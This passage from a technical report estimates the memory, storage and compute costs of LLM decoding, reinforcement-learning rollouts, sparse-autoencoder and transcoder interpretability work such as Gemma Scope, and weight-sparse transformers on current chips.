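- **Stacking memory and logic.** Placing compute logic in the base of an HBM stack keeps the bandwidth the same and uses a half to a third of the power. Custom designs with denser vertical connections could also raise the bandwidth. Stacked chips are hard to cool, though decode needs so little arithmetic that designers could run the logic slowly.
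- **Faster messages between chips.** Networks with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory would all reduce delays.

Ma and Patterson support these research proposals with rough comparisons, not measurements of working systems. Sankaralingam's model does support the point about delays. It predicts that more bandwidth could double or triple the speed, after which the time chips spend synchronising becomes the main limit.

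### Bandwidth that goes unused

In measurements from May 2026, decode speed did not rise in proportion to memory bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, one conversation at a time. For Qwen-2.5-7B with a short context, the L4, a small GPU with 300 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, reached 81 percent of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27 percent of the speed its own bandwidth allows.

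Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead. A processor outside the GPU has to start each of the many small operations that make up a token, and a fast GPU finishes them so quickly that starting them takes much of the total time. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence of operations once and then replays it. The time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds on the H100, but by only 3 percent on the L4. Reading the data should take the H100 between 4 and 5 milliseconds, so removing the overhead closed less than a third of the gap, and something else must account for the rest.

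The H100 has 64 percent more bandwidth than the A100, but in Chen's figures it ran Llama 3.1 8B only about 20 percent faster at a context of 2,048 tokens. That is a smaller gain than the MLSYSIM simulation of a similar case would suggest. At 16,384 tokens the H100 was 59 percent faster, almost matching its advantage in bandwidth, even though each chip was using barely a fifth of its available bandwidth.

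This finding is consistent with Ma and Patterson's diagnosis for large services. Bigger models have bigger matrices, so a fixed overhead per operation matters less, and the benefit of CUDA Graphs shrank from 26 to 11 percent when Chen ran four conversations together. Those four conversations also produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second as one. The finding matters more for people who run small models on one prompt at a time, as researchers often do. The L4, which rented for $0.30 an hour, took 17.4 milliseconds per token with weights of about 4 bits, while the H100, which rented for $3.50 an hour, took 11.8 milliseconds with 16-bit weights.

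Small matrices can also leave part of an H100 idle because they don't occupy all of its processing blocks. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) timed a 3-billion-parameter model in 32-bit arithmetic with 32 sequences at once. Most of the model's layers were too small to fill the H100, and the cheaper L40S was about as fast or faster on every layer except the widest.

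### Decode inside capability training

Like serving customers, training reasoning models depends on decode. After pretraining, developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of answers to each problem, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain that this takes so much compute because every update changes the model, which then has to generate fresh answers for the next update, whereas pretraining uses a fixed collection of text.

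Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed each stage while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 32 GPUs. A step took 185 seconds on average. Generating answers took 134 seconds, or 72 percent, and updating the weights took 31. Most of the remaining time went into recomputing the probability the model assigned to each token. By the counting rules from the pretraining case, generation takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, recomputing the probabilities takes another 2, and the update takes 6. Generation was therefore about a fifth of the arithmetic but nearly three quarters of the time. The chips did arithmetic about 13 times as fast during the update as during generation.

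Other measurements vary with answer length and the kind of task. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports 66 to 73 percent for mathematics and 56 percent for an office assistant that uses software tools. Gholipour and colleagues found 49 percent on data that imitate everyday use and 58 percent when the model reasoned at length, and cite earlier work with shares from about 70 to over 90 percent. These are all shares of time in reinforcement learning. A laboratory's total training budget also includes pretraining, where chips spend no time on decode.

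A few very long answers cause much of the delay. In the production run that *ARC* (2026) describes, the median answer had 13,400 tokens, one in ten had more than 69,400, and the software cut answers off at 100,000. If the update has to wait for every answer, the batch shrinks until only the longest are left. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that 30 to 80 percent of the generation time passed with eight or fewer answers left, or at most one for every two GPUs. At that stage, the chips are used as poorly as the single H100 with a single user, or worse.

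Some of the answers also turn out to be useless for training. A common method scores each answer relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If a model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group of answers. Training software often discards such groups. In *ARC*'s data, the share of groups kept after filtering fell from 53 to 27 percent over 88 steps, so by the end the model was generating nearly four groups for each one used in training.

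Developers have two main ways to shorten the wait. The first is to run generation and training at the same time on separate chips. Iso and colleagues tried this with three quarters of their machines (12 of 16) generating and the rest training. The drawback is that the model learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself. According to *Seer* (2025), many developers still prefer to wait for fresh answers because training is more stable that way.

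Speculative decoding avoids this problem. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so several tokens of the same answer share one read of the weights. Iso and colleagues generated answers 1.5 times as fast in this way, but the whole step became only 1.35 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before. If generation takes a share R of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole step speeds up by at most

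1 ÷ (R ÷ s + 1 − R)

The same rule gives a rough estimate for Intern-S2-Preview, a large model for scientific work. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that doubling generation speed made the entire reinforcement learning process 1.7 times as fast, which implies that generation had taken about 82 percent of the time. Speculative decoding needs careful tuning, however. When Iso and colleagues let the draft model propose seven tokens at a time instead of three, generation on the same task became slower than without any drafts. A draft model also takes up memory, which is already scarce in these runs because the weights, gradients, optimiser data and KV cache all share it (*NgramRL*, 2026).

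A large part of capability research is therefore memory-bound too, and laboratories have strong commercial reasons to make it faster. Gholipour and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning also serves alignment and safety training, which could benefit from many of the same improvements.

### Chips built for inference

Because prefill and decode place different demands on hardware, large services often run them on separate machines, and chip designers have begun to specialise in the same way. Google's TPU 8i is designed for serving. Groq's LPX architecture spreads a model over many chips so that the data it is working with stays entirely in fast on-chip memory. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that such designs suit decode because it gains more from a watt used to move data than from a watt used for arithmetic. GPUs remain the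 better choice for prefill and training.

Chips like these could be awkward for research that needs more than a model's answers. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass to be kept in memory, and full training on Beam's recipe stores 14 bytes per parameter, not counting gradients and activations, instead of the 1 byte in the example above. A system with only on-chip memory would therefore need at least 14 times as many chips to train a model as to serve it. High bandwidth flash would be hard to use for reinforcement learning, because it would have to be completely rewritten about 500 times a day if the weights changed every two or three minutes, as in Iso and colleagues' experiment.

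Designers could go further and build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The chip would not have to fetch weights, but nobody could update them, so it couldn't be used for training. It could still compute gradients with respect to activations, which some methods for studying models require, because this uses the weights without changing them. But the chip would need circuits that can multiply by each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, as well as room to store activations, and someone designing purely for decode has little reason to include either.

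Reading activations demands less of the hardware. Any chip that runs a model has to compute them, and for a model 8,192 numbers wide, the output of one layer takes only 16 kilobytes per token. Software is more likely to be the obstacle. A researcher can copy activations out of a GPU with a few lines of code, but on LPX the compiler fixes in advance what happens in every clock cycle, so it would have to schedule the copying too. A laboratory that moves its serving to specialised chips may therefore be unable to use them for some kinds of research when customers are not using them.

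### The memory shortage

The memory that decode needs is in severely short supply. HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and manufacturers make it from the same supply of silicon wafers as other DRAM. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, a Samsung executive said that HBM could make up nearly 30 percent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 percent the year before. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM. Micron's chief executive expects supply in 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than in 2026.

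Memory prices have risen far faster than output. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369%* cites estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. Ordinary DRAM had gone from 20 or 30 cents per gigabit to about $2, and HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, was heading towards $4. At $4 per gigabit, the memory to hold one user's 100,000-token cache in the example above would cost about $1,050.

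The surge has also interrupted the fall in ordinary DRAM prices that Ma and Patterson recorded up to 2025. They regard the surge as temporary and expect HBM to become more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM in the long run. But for now, moving rarely used data out of HBM saves less money than it would have two years ago.

SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the company has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. Buyers without such agreements will have to compete for the rest. Price forecasts differ. TechRadar quotes the chairman of Transcend, a maker of memory products, as expecting prices to level off, while the research firm TrendForce predicts that contract prices for conventional DRAM will rise another 10 to 15 percent in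 the last quarter of 2026. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) raises the possibility that the factories now being built will eventually produce more memory than the market needs.

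## Gemma Scope and the cost of storing activations

Interpretability research examines a model's activations to try to work out how it arrives at its answers. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 2 models, and described the engineering behind it. The team could keep its chips about as busy as in a good pretraining run, but only because it stored more than 20 petabytes of activations and found a way to read them back fast enough.

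### How a sparse autoencoder learns

Single activations are hard to interpret because a model uses each one to help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations for one token, at one place in the model, as a sum of a few features. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), shows a feature that becomes active on idioms. Researchers don't specify an SAE's features in advance.

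Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE by two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the features. There are many more features than activations, but the function σ sets most of them to zero. In Gemma Scope, σ keeps a value that exceeds a learned threshold and replaces any other value with zero. Each column of W_dec holds the pattern of activations that one feature contributes. Training adjusts both matrices, the biases b and the thresholds to reduce this loss:

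loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality, so DeepMind trained several SAEs at each place in the model, each with a different value of λ.

Each training step uses a batch of 4,096 activations. If they came straight from the model in reading order, four texts of 1,024 tokens would fill the batch, so the SAE would learn from only four subjects at a time. Lieberum and colleagues therefore saved the activations first and shuffled them in buckets of about a million. They guess that a more thorough shuffle would hardly help, but they didn't test this systematically. Saving the activations also lets many SAEs train on the same ones.

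### Twenty pebibytes

Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each layer has three sites where an SAE reads activations: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream. The MLP is a block that processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which every part of the model adds its output.

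The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total, or over 2,000 SAEs if those trained with different values of λ are counted separately. The smallest SAEs have 16,384 features each and were trained on 4 billion tokens. The largest have about a million features each and were trained on 16 billion tokens, and the rest were trained on 8 billion. A million-feature SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model has 7.5 billion parameters.

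Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma Scope's total compute at over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Google DeepMind puts it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures roughly agree under the 6-FLOP rule from the pretraining case. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20 percent of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15 percent of that is 6.6 × 10²². The training figure for Gemma 2 9B excludes the compute a larger model used to produce the predictions it learned from. Reflection's Beam run used about 50 times as much compute as all of Gemma Scope.

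The storage follows from the size of the models. Lieberum and colleagues kept every activation as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token at one site | 3,584 | 2,304 |
| Bytes per token at one site | 14,336 | 9,216 |
| One site, 8 billion tokens | 115 TB | 74 TB |
| Sites | 126 | 78 |
| All sites | 14.5 PB | 5.7 PB |

The sum is 20.2 petabytes, or 17.9 pebibytes, the binary unit DeepMind uses. Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 pebibytes for the same set. Adding the longer runs, the 27-billion-parameter model, and a reserve of spare tokens brings the total to about 20 pebibytes. Storing the activations as 16-bit numbers would have halved the total. DeepMind found that finished SAEs work practically as well in 16 bits, but it did all the training in 32.

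### Reading from disk

An SAE's arithmetic is easy to count. For n activations and M features, the encoder and the decoder each hold n × M weights. Counted as in the pretraining case, the forward pass takes 4nM FLOPs and the gradients of the weights another 4nM. Passing the error back from the decoder to the features adds 2nM. The backward pass can stop there, because the SAE doesn't change the language model that produced its input. The total is about 10 FLOPs per activation per feature, so the work done with each byte from disk is

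10 × n × M ÷ 4n = 2.5 × M

The number of FLOPs an SAE does per byte read does not depend on the width of the model. For an SAE with 131,072 features, it is about 328,000. This is far above the 295 FLOPs per byte needed to keep an H100 busy when it reads from its own memory (HBM), but disks are far slower than HBM. Pretraining a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion FLOPs per byte of text, if each token takes 4 bytes, which is why developers seldom worry about how fast they can read text.

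Dividing the arithmetic speed by 2.5 × M gives the read speed needed to keep the chips supplied. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed one batch for a 131,072-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds, which works out to about 428 trillion FLOPs a second by this count.

| Features | FLOPs per byte read | Read speed for eight TPUv3 | Read speed for one H100 at 40% of peak |
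|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 41,000 | 10.4 GB/s | 9.7 GB/s |
| 131,072 | 328,000 | 1.3 GB/s | 1.2 GB/s |
| 1,048,576 | 2.6 million | 0.16 GB/s | 0.15 GB/s |

The 1.3 gigabytes a second agrees with the paper, which says that training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires more than 1 gibibyte a second. The reported utilisation of 50.8 percent is closer to the 52 percent given by counting 12 FLOPs, as the 6-FLOP rule would, than to the 43 percent given by counting 10, so the team probably used the rule. With either count, utilisation was much higher than in Beam's run.

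An ordinary hard drive reads perhaps a quarter of a gigabyte a second, so each training job needs at least five drives in parallel. Five jobs with different values of λ would need at least 25 if each read the data separately. DeepMind avoided this by having all the training jobs for a site read from the buffers of several shared data servers. The servers divided the site's stored activations among themselves, and each kept a buffer of batches, replacing the oldest with new ones from disk. A job that fell behind, for instance after a crash, could read what it had missed when the servers went through the data again. As a result, different SAEs saw somewhat different data in a different order, which the team considered a minor drawback.

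The next bottleneck was copying data from the host computer to the chips. For small SAEs, copying a batch took longer than the training step, so DeepMind divided the batch and sent each chip only its part. For large SAEs, it divided the features among the chips instead. A 131,072-feature SAE has 940 million parameters, and with a divided batch the chips would have to add up 3.8 gigabytes of gradients every 45 milliseconds. With divided features, they exchange little more than partial reconstructions, which total 59 megabytes per batch.

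### Storing or recomputing

Instead of storing activations, a team can rerun the language model to regenerate them during SAE training. For Gemma 2 9B, a full forward pass takes about 18 billion FLOPs per token, and running the model only to the middle layer takes half that. Training a 131,072-feature SAE takes 4.7 billion FLOPs per token, so producing its input takes about twice as much compute as training it. For a 16,384-feature SAE, producing the input takes 16 times as much compute as training.

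A single forward pass of the 9-billion-parameter model produces the activations for all 126 sites. Running the model once over 8 billion tokens takes about 0.2 percent of Gemma Scope's total compute, but a separate pass for each of the roughly 2,000 SAEs would have more than doubled the project's compute. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on a smaller scale for an image generator. Generating the images and extracting activations took about 11 GPU-hours, while training all the SAEs took about 672.

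Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, though they add that this depends on the model and the infrastructure. For a team that rents everything, storage can cost more. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, running Gemma 2 9B up to its middle layer for 8 billion tokens costs about $100. Storing one site's 115 terabytes in the cloud costs $2,300 a month at $20 per terabyte, which is close to common list prices. That would pay for 22 more passes, more than enough to regenerate the activations for each of the roughly ten SAEs DeepMind trained at a typical site. A company with its own disks pays much less for storage.

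Recomputing also makes sense when disks are slow or full, or when researchers know all their settings beforehand and can train every SAE from one stream of activations. But DeepMind wanted to be able to change the sparsity and retrain at will.

A more recent result suggests that much of the storage may be unnecessary. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for a fixed number of steps but varied the number of different activations, so smaller collections were repeated more often. Their main measure, explained variance, is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It rose quickly as the collection grew and then levelled off. In the longest runs, of 1.28 billion tokens, SAEs with about 16,000 features needed only 20 million different activations, and those with about 128,000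 needed 160 million. Compared with keeping every activation, this cuts storage by factors of 64 and 8, respectively. For the smaller SAE, storage falls from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes.

Reusing activations also saves arithmetic compared with generating fresh ones for every step. If N is the number of training tokens, U the number of different activations, and C the compute per token for each task, the saving is

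N × (C_generate + C_SAE) ÷ (U × C_generate + N × C_SAE)

Reaching the middle of the model takes about 8 billion FLOPs, which gives a factor of 11 for the small SAE and 2 for the large one. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times. They also trained each SAE only once, so the size of random variation is unknown.

This shortcut is risky for safety work because it can miss rare features, which may be the ones researchers most want to keep when looking for signs of rare and dangerous behaviour. A feature that occurs with probability p is missing from a collection of U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and repeating those activations can't recover it. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in 8 billion, but has a 20 percent chance of being absent from 160 million. The loss would barely change explained variance.

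### Gemma Scope 2 and circuit tracing

An SAE describes what is present at one site, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder comes closer to that. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output through a few features, so it needs two lists of activations per token instead of one. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) go further. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper on the method, write the reconstructed output of layer ℓ as

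ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k. Every pair of layers needs a decoder matrix of its own. With L layers, F features per layer and n activations, the number of weights is

(L + L(L + 1) ÷ 2) × F × n

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 features per layer would have 444 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the model itself. At 4 bytes each, the weights and the optimiser's two running averages would fill the memory of 67 H100s. A CLT also needs the activations from every layer for the same token, so a batch of 4,096 tokens would take 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 59 megabytes for one set of activations from a single layer.

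In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on a Llama model with about a billion parameters and 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. By the formula, this CLT has about 20 billion parameters. If each token went through once, the chips reached about 7 percent of their peak, even counting every decoder multiplication. Draye and colleagues store activations as 8-bit numbers and compress them, which they say cut the cache from about 20 terabytes to about 4. In their own tests, the method shrank the data by a factor of up to 3.6, somewhat less than those totals imply, and introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent.

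Most features are zero, so the software can skip their decoder rows. In tests by Draye and colleagues with 65,536 features, skipping was faster than the full multiplication only when fewer than about 100 features were active. At about 100, the two took the same time, even though skipping did about 650 times less arithmetic. Each token looks up its own rows, so the hardware reuses little data, much as when a language model generates text one token at a time.

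DeepMind's second release showed the same growth. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's December announcement, reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If the team again stored activations for 8 billion tokens as 4-byte numbers, three sites and the MLP input at every layer would account for about 83 petabytes, half of it from the largest model. Longer runs and data from the chat versions could explain the rest.

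*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mostly describes what changed. The single-layer SAEs kept the earlier chip arrangement and shuffling, and the paper mentions no change to the shared data servers. For models that span several layers, the team split the decoder weights across many chips and hardly divided the batch, to avoid adding up full gradients. It also started these models from finished single-layer ones, which take less compute to train, and left out features that duplicated one from an earlier layer. Even so, the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the others it settled for crosscoders, a related design, on four layers each.

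McDougall and colleagues also credit software that skips inactive features with making compute grow in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. However, they write in an appendix that they used the software with a different type of SAE from the one they released, and found no benefit in extending it to the released type. They add that they usually trained multi-layer models as the other type before converting them, so it is unclear how much of the release benefited from the software.

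Once a CLT exists, tracing a prompt takes little compute. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how strongly one feature drives another. The strength of an edge is the activity of the source feature times a fixed weight, and one backward pass from a target feature gives all the edges leading into it. With about 100 active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens needs about 10,000 passes. On a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, these would take an H100 less than a minute at 40 percent of peak. Ameisen and colleagues say that a CLT takes a lot of resources up front but that later uses make this worthwhile. They trained versions with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. At this stage, researchers' time is probably scarcer than compute, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds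 of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Whether SAEs are worth it

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's own interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read the activations directly. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has about 3,600 parameters, compared with 940 million in a 131,072-feature SAE. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

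In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several other uses for SAEs, such as finding poor-quality datasets and misleading correlations. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that apparent advantages repeatedly disappeared once they put real effort into the competing method.

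Supporters of SAEs can answer that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what a researcher already knows to look for, while an SAE may reveal something nobody expected. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after its negative result. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs, but still interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and trace large circuits. Other organisations have also kept investing. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications of circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode.

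Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on discovery as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. This result also weakens the case for using explained variance to decide how many activations to store. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a CLT can reproduce the correct output while misrepresenting a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

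The method that uses fewer resources therefore has the better record for detecting a known kind of behaviour. The case for using petabytes of storage on SAEs depends on discovery, where they have fewer alternatives that use less compute and storage, but where their reliability is also in question.

### The same coverage for a frontier model

Developers of frontier models rarely publish the number of layers or the width, so the estimate below uses two large open models instead. It assumes three sites per layer, all as wide as the model, with five SAEs per site and 8 billion tokens for each. It keeps Gemma Scope's ratio of about 37 features per activation. The row on reuse assumes 2-byte numbers. It also assumes that the activations needed grow roughly in line with the number of features, as Koriagin and colleagues found at much smaller sizes.

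| | Gemma 2 9B | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 42 | 61 | 126 |
| Width | 3,584 | 7,168 | 16,384 |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 262,000 | 599,000 |
| Storage, everything in 4 bytes | 14.5 PB | 42 PB | 198 PB |
| Storage, 2 bytes and reuse | 0.14 PB | 0.8 PB | 9 PB |
| FLOPs to train the SAEs | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| H100-hours at 40% of peak | 17,000 | 97,000 | 1.0 million |
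| Share of the model's pretraining FLOPs | 5% | 4% | 4% |

The share of pretraining compute hardly changes, because an SAE with a fixed ratio of features to activations grows with the square of the width, as a model's layers do. The share would fall for a developer that trains its model on more text. Disk speed would matter less than it did for Gemma Scope, since an SAE with 599,000 features needs about 0.26 gigabytes a second per H100. Storage capacity would matter more, because at the rental prices used above, the computation for the largest model would cost about $2.1 million, while storing all 198 petabytes of activations would cost about $4 million a month.

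A laboratory could avoid most of that by working through ten layers at a time and deleting the activations afterwards, so that it would need about 16 petabytes at once. Rerunning the model for each group of layers would take about 33,000 H100-hours, or 3 percent of the time needed to train the SAEs.

These figures are for covering a model as thoroughly as Gemma Scope did, which may not be enough, because Google DeepMind thinks a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of features. A CLT would be much harder to fit in memory. If a laboratory spread 30 million features, the most that Anthropic used on Haiku, evenly over the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, the CLT would have about 32 trillion parameters. Its weights and optimiser data would fill the memory of nearly 4,800 H100s before training began.

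## Models trained with sparse weights so that they can be understood

Researchers use SAEs to try to untangle a model after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. SAE features are sparse in a different sense, in that few are active at once, but each one connects to all the activations the SAE reads. Sparse weights make a model easier to follow, but today's chips run such models very inefficiently.

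### Forcing weights to zero

Most of the models have 8 layers and are 2,048 numbers wide. A standard model of that shape has about 400 million weights in its layers. Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written.

After each update, the software keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and k shrinks steadily over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The software also leaves every neuron at least four connections, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working. About 99 percent of the weights in one of the resulting models are zero. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network, which helps somewhat.

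### Isolating a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they freeze the model and give each node (a neuron or another single channel) a switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value. An optimiser then sets the switches to minimise

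task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how strongly it favours small circuits. The results depend heavily on settings like c, so each combination of model and task takes 256 pruning runs, or about 5,000 runs to cover all 20 tasks for one model.

The quotation mark circuit in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The messier circuit for counting nested brackets averages a depth signal over the whole text, which led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did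 dense models of similar ability.

### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Gao and colleagues compare models by pruning each one to the same loss on a task. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted ordinary code equally well. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves this trade-off. Training on more text, by contrast, lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits bigger. The method has not yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

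Small circuits may also be misleading. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the difference in size, though it was less consistent on one of his three tasks. He then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't normally do. In another test, many circuits failed on sentences that the full model usually completed correctly.

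Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method, not in sparse training. He also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average value, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones. His results still weaken the evidence for the factor of 16, because that figure depends on pruning.

Sparse models also did better on a test that doesn't use these circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time, had a language model describe where each removal mattered, and checked each description on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description that passes the test.

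### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. They give the range in a discussion of limitations and don't break it down. If the estimate held for a model like Beam, the 21.9-day training run would take 6 to 60 years on the same chips.

Later publications have repeated the estimate without checking it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same range, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says only that sparse training takes substantially more compute. In Drori's tests, his training code ran about three times as fast as the original. If that gain applied in full, the range would fall to roughly 30 to 330.

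### Why chips can't skip scattered zeros

A GPU loads and multiplies a matrix in whole blocks. It could skip a block that contained only zeros, but scattered weights leave few such blocks. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero and their positions are random, a 16 by 16 block is all zeros only 8 percent of the time, and a 64 by 64 block practically never is. The chip therefore uses nearly all its bandwidth and arithmetic on zeros.

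Software can instead store only the nonzero weights, along with their positions, and process them on the GPU's general-purpose circuits. According to Gao and colleagues, these circuits perform about 60 trillion FLOPs a second on an H100, compared with 989 trillion for the matrix units. In theory, this approach is faster than using the matrix units when fewer than 6 percent of the weights are nonzero, but in their tests it was faster only below 1 percent.

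Activations cause another delay. However few weights are left, the chip has to load each token's activations and write back the results. For a matrix of width d in which a share s of the weights is nonzero, arithmetic intensity can't exceed

s × d ÷ 2

A matrix 2,048 wide with 1 percent of its weights nonzero requires about 10 FLOPs per byte of activations moved, too few to keep even the slower circuits busy, which takes 18. Moving the activations takes 2.4 nanoseconds per token, while multiplying the full matrix, zeros included, takes 8.5. Skipping every zero would therefore make the multiplication at most 3.5 times as fast, unless the software can keep activations on the chip between operations. For a matrix 16,384 wide, the limit is 28 times.

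### Two zeros in every four

Some GPUs can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip stores the other two along with their positions and does half the multiplications. The doubled peak speed that NVIDIA lists for the H100 depends on this pattern. Gao and colleagues tried the pattern and usually got less than the theoretical twofold speedup. One difficulty is that the backward pass uses the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so the software has to prepare it in both forms.

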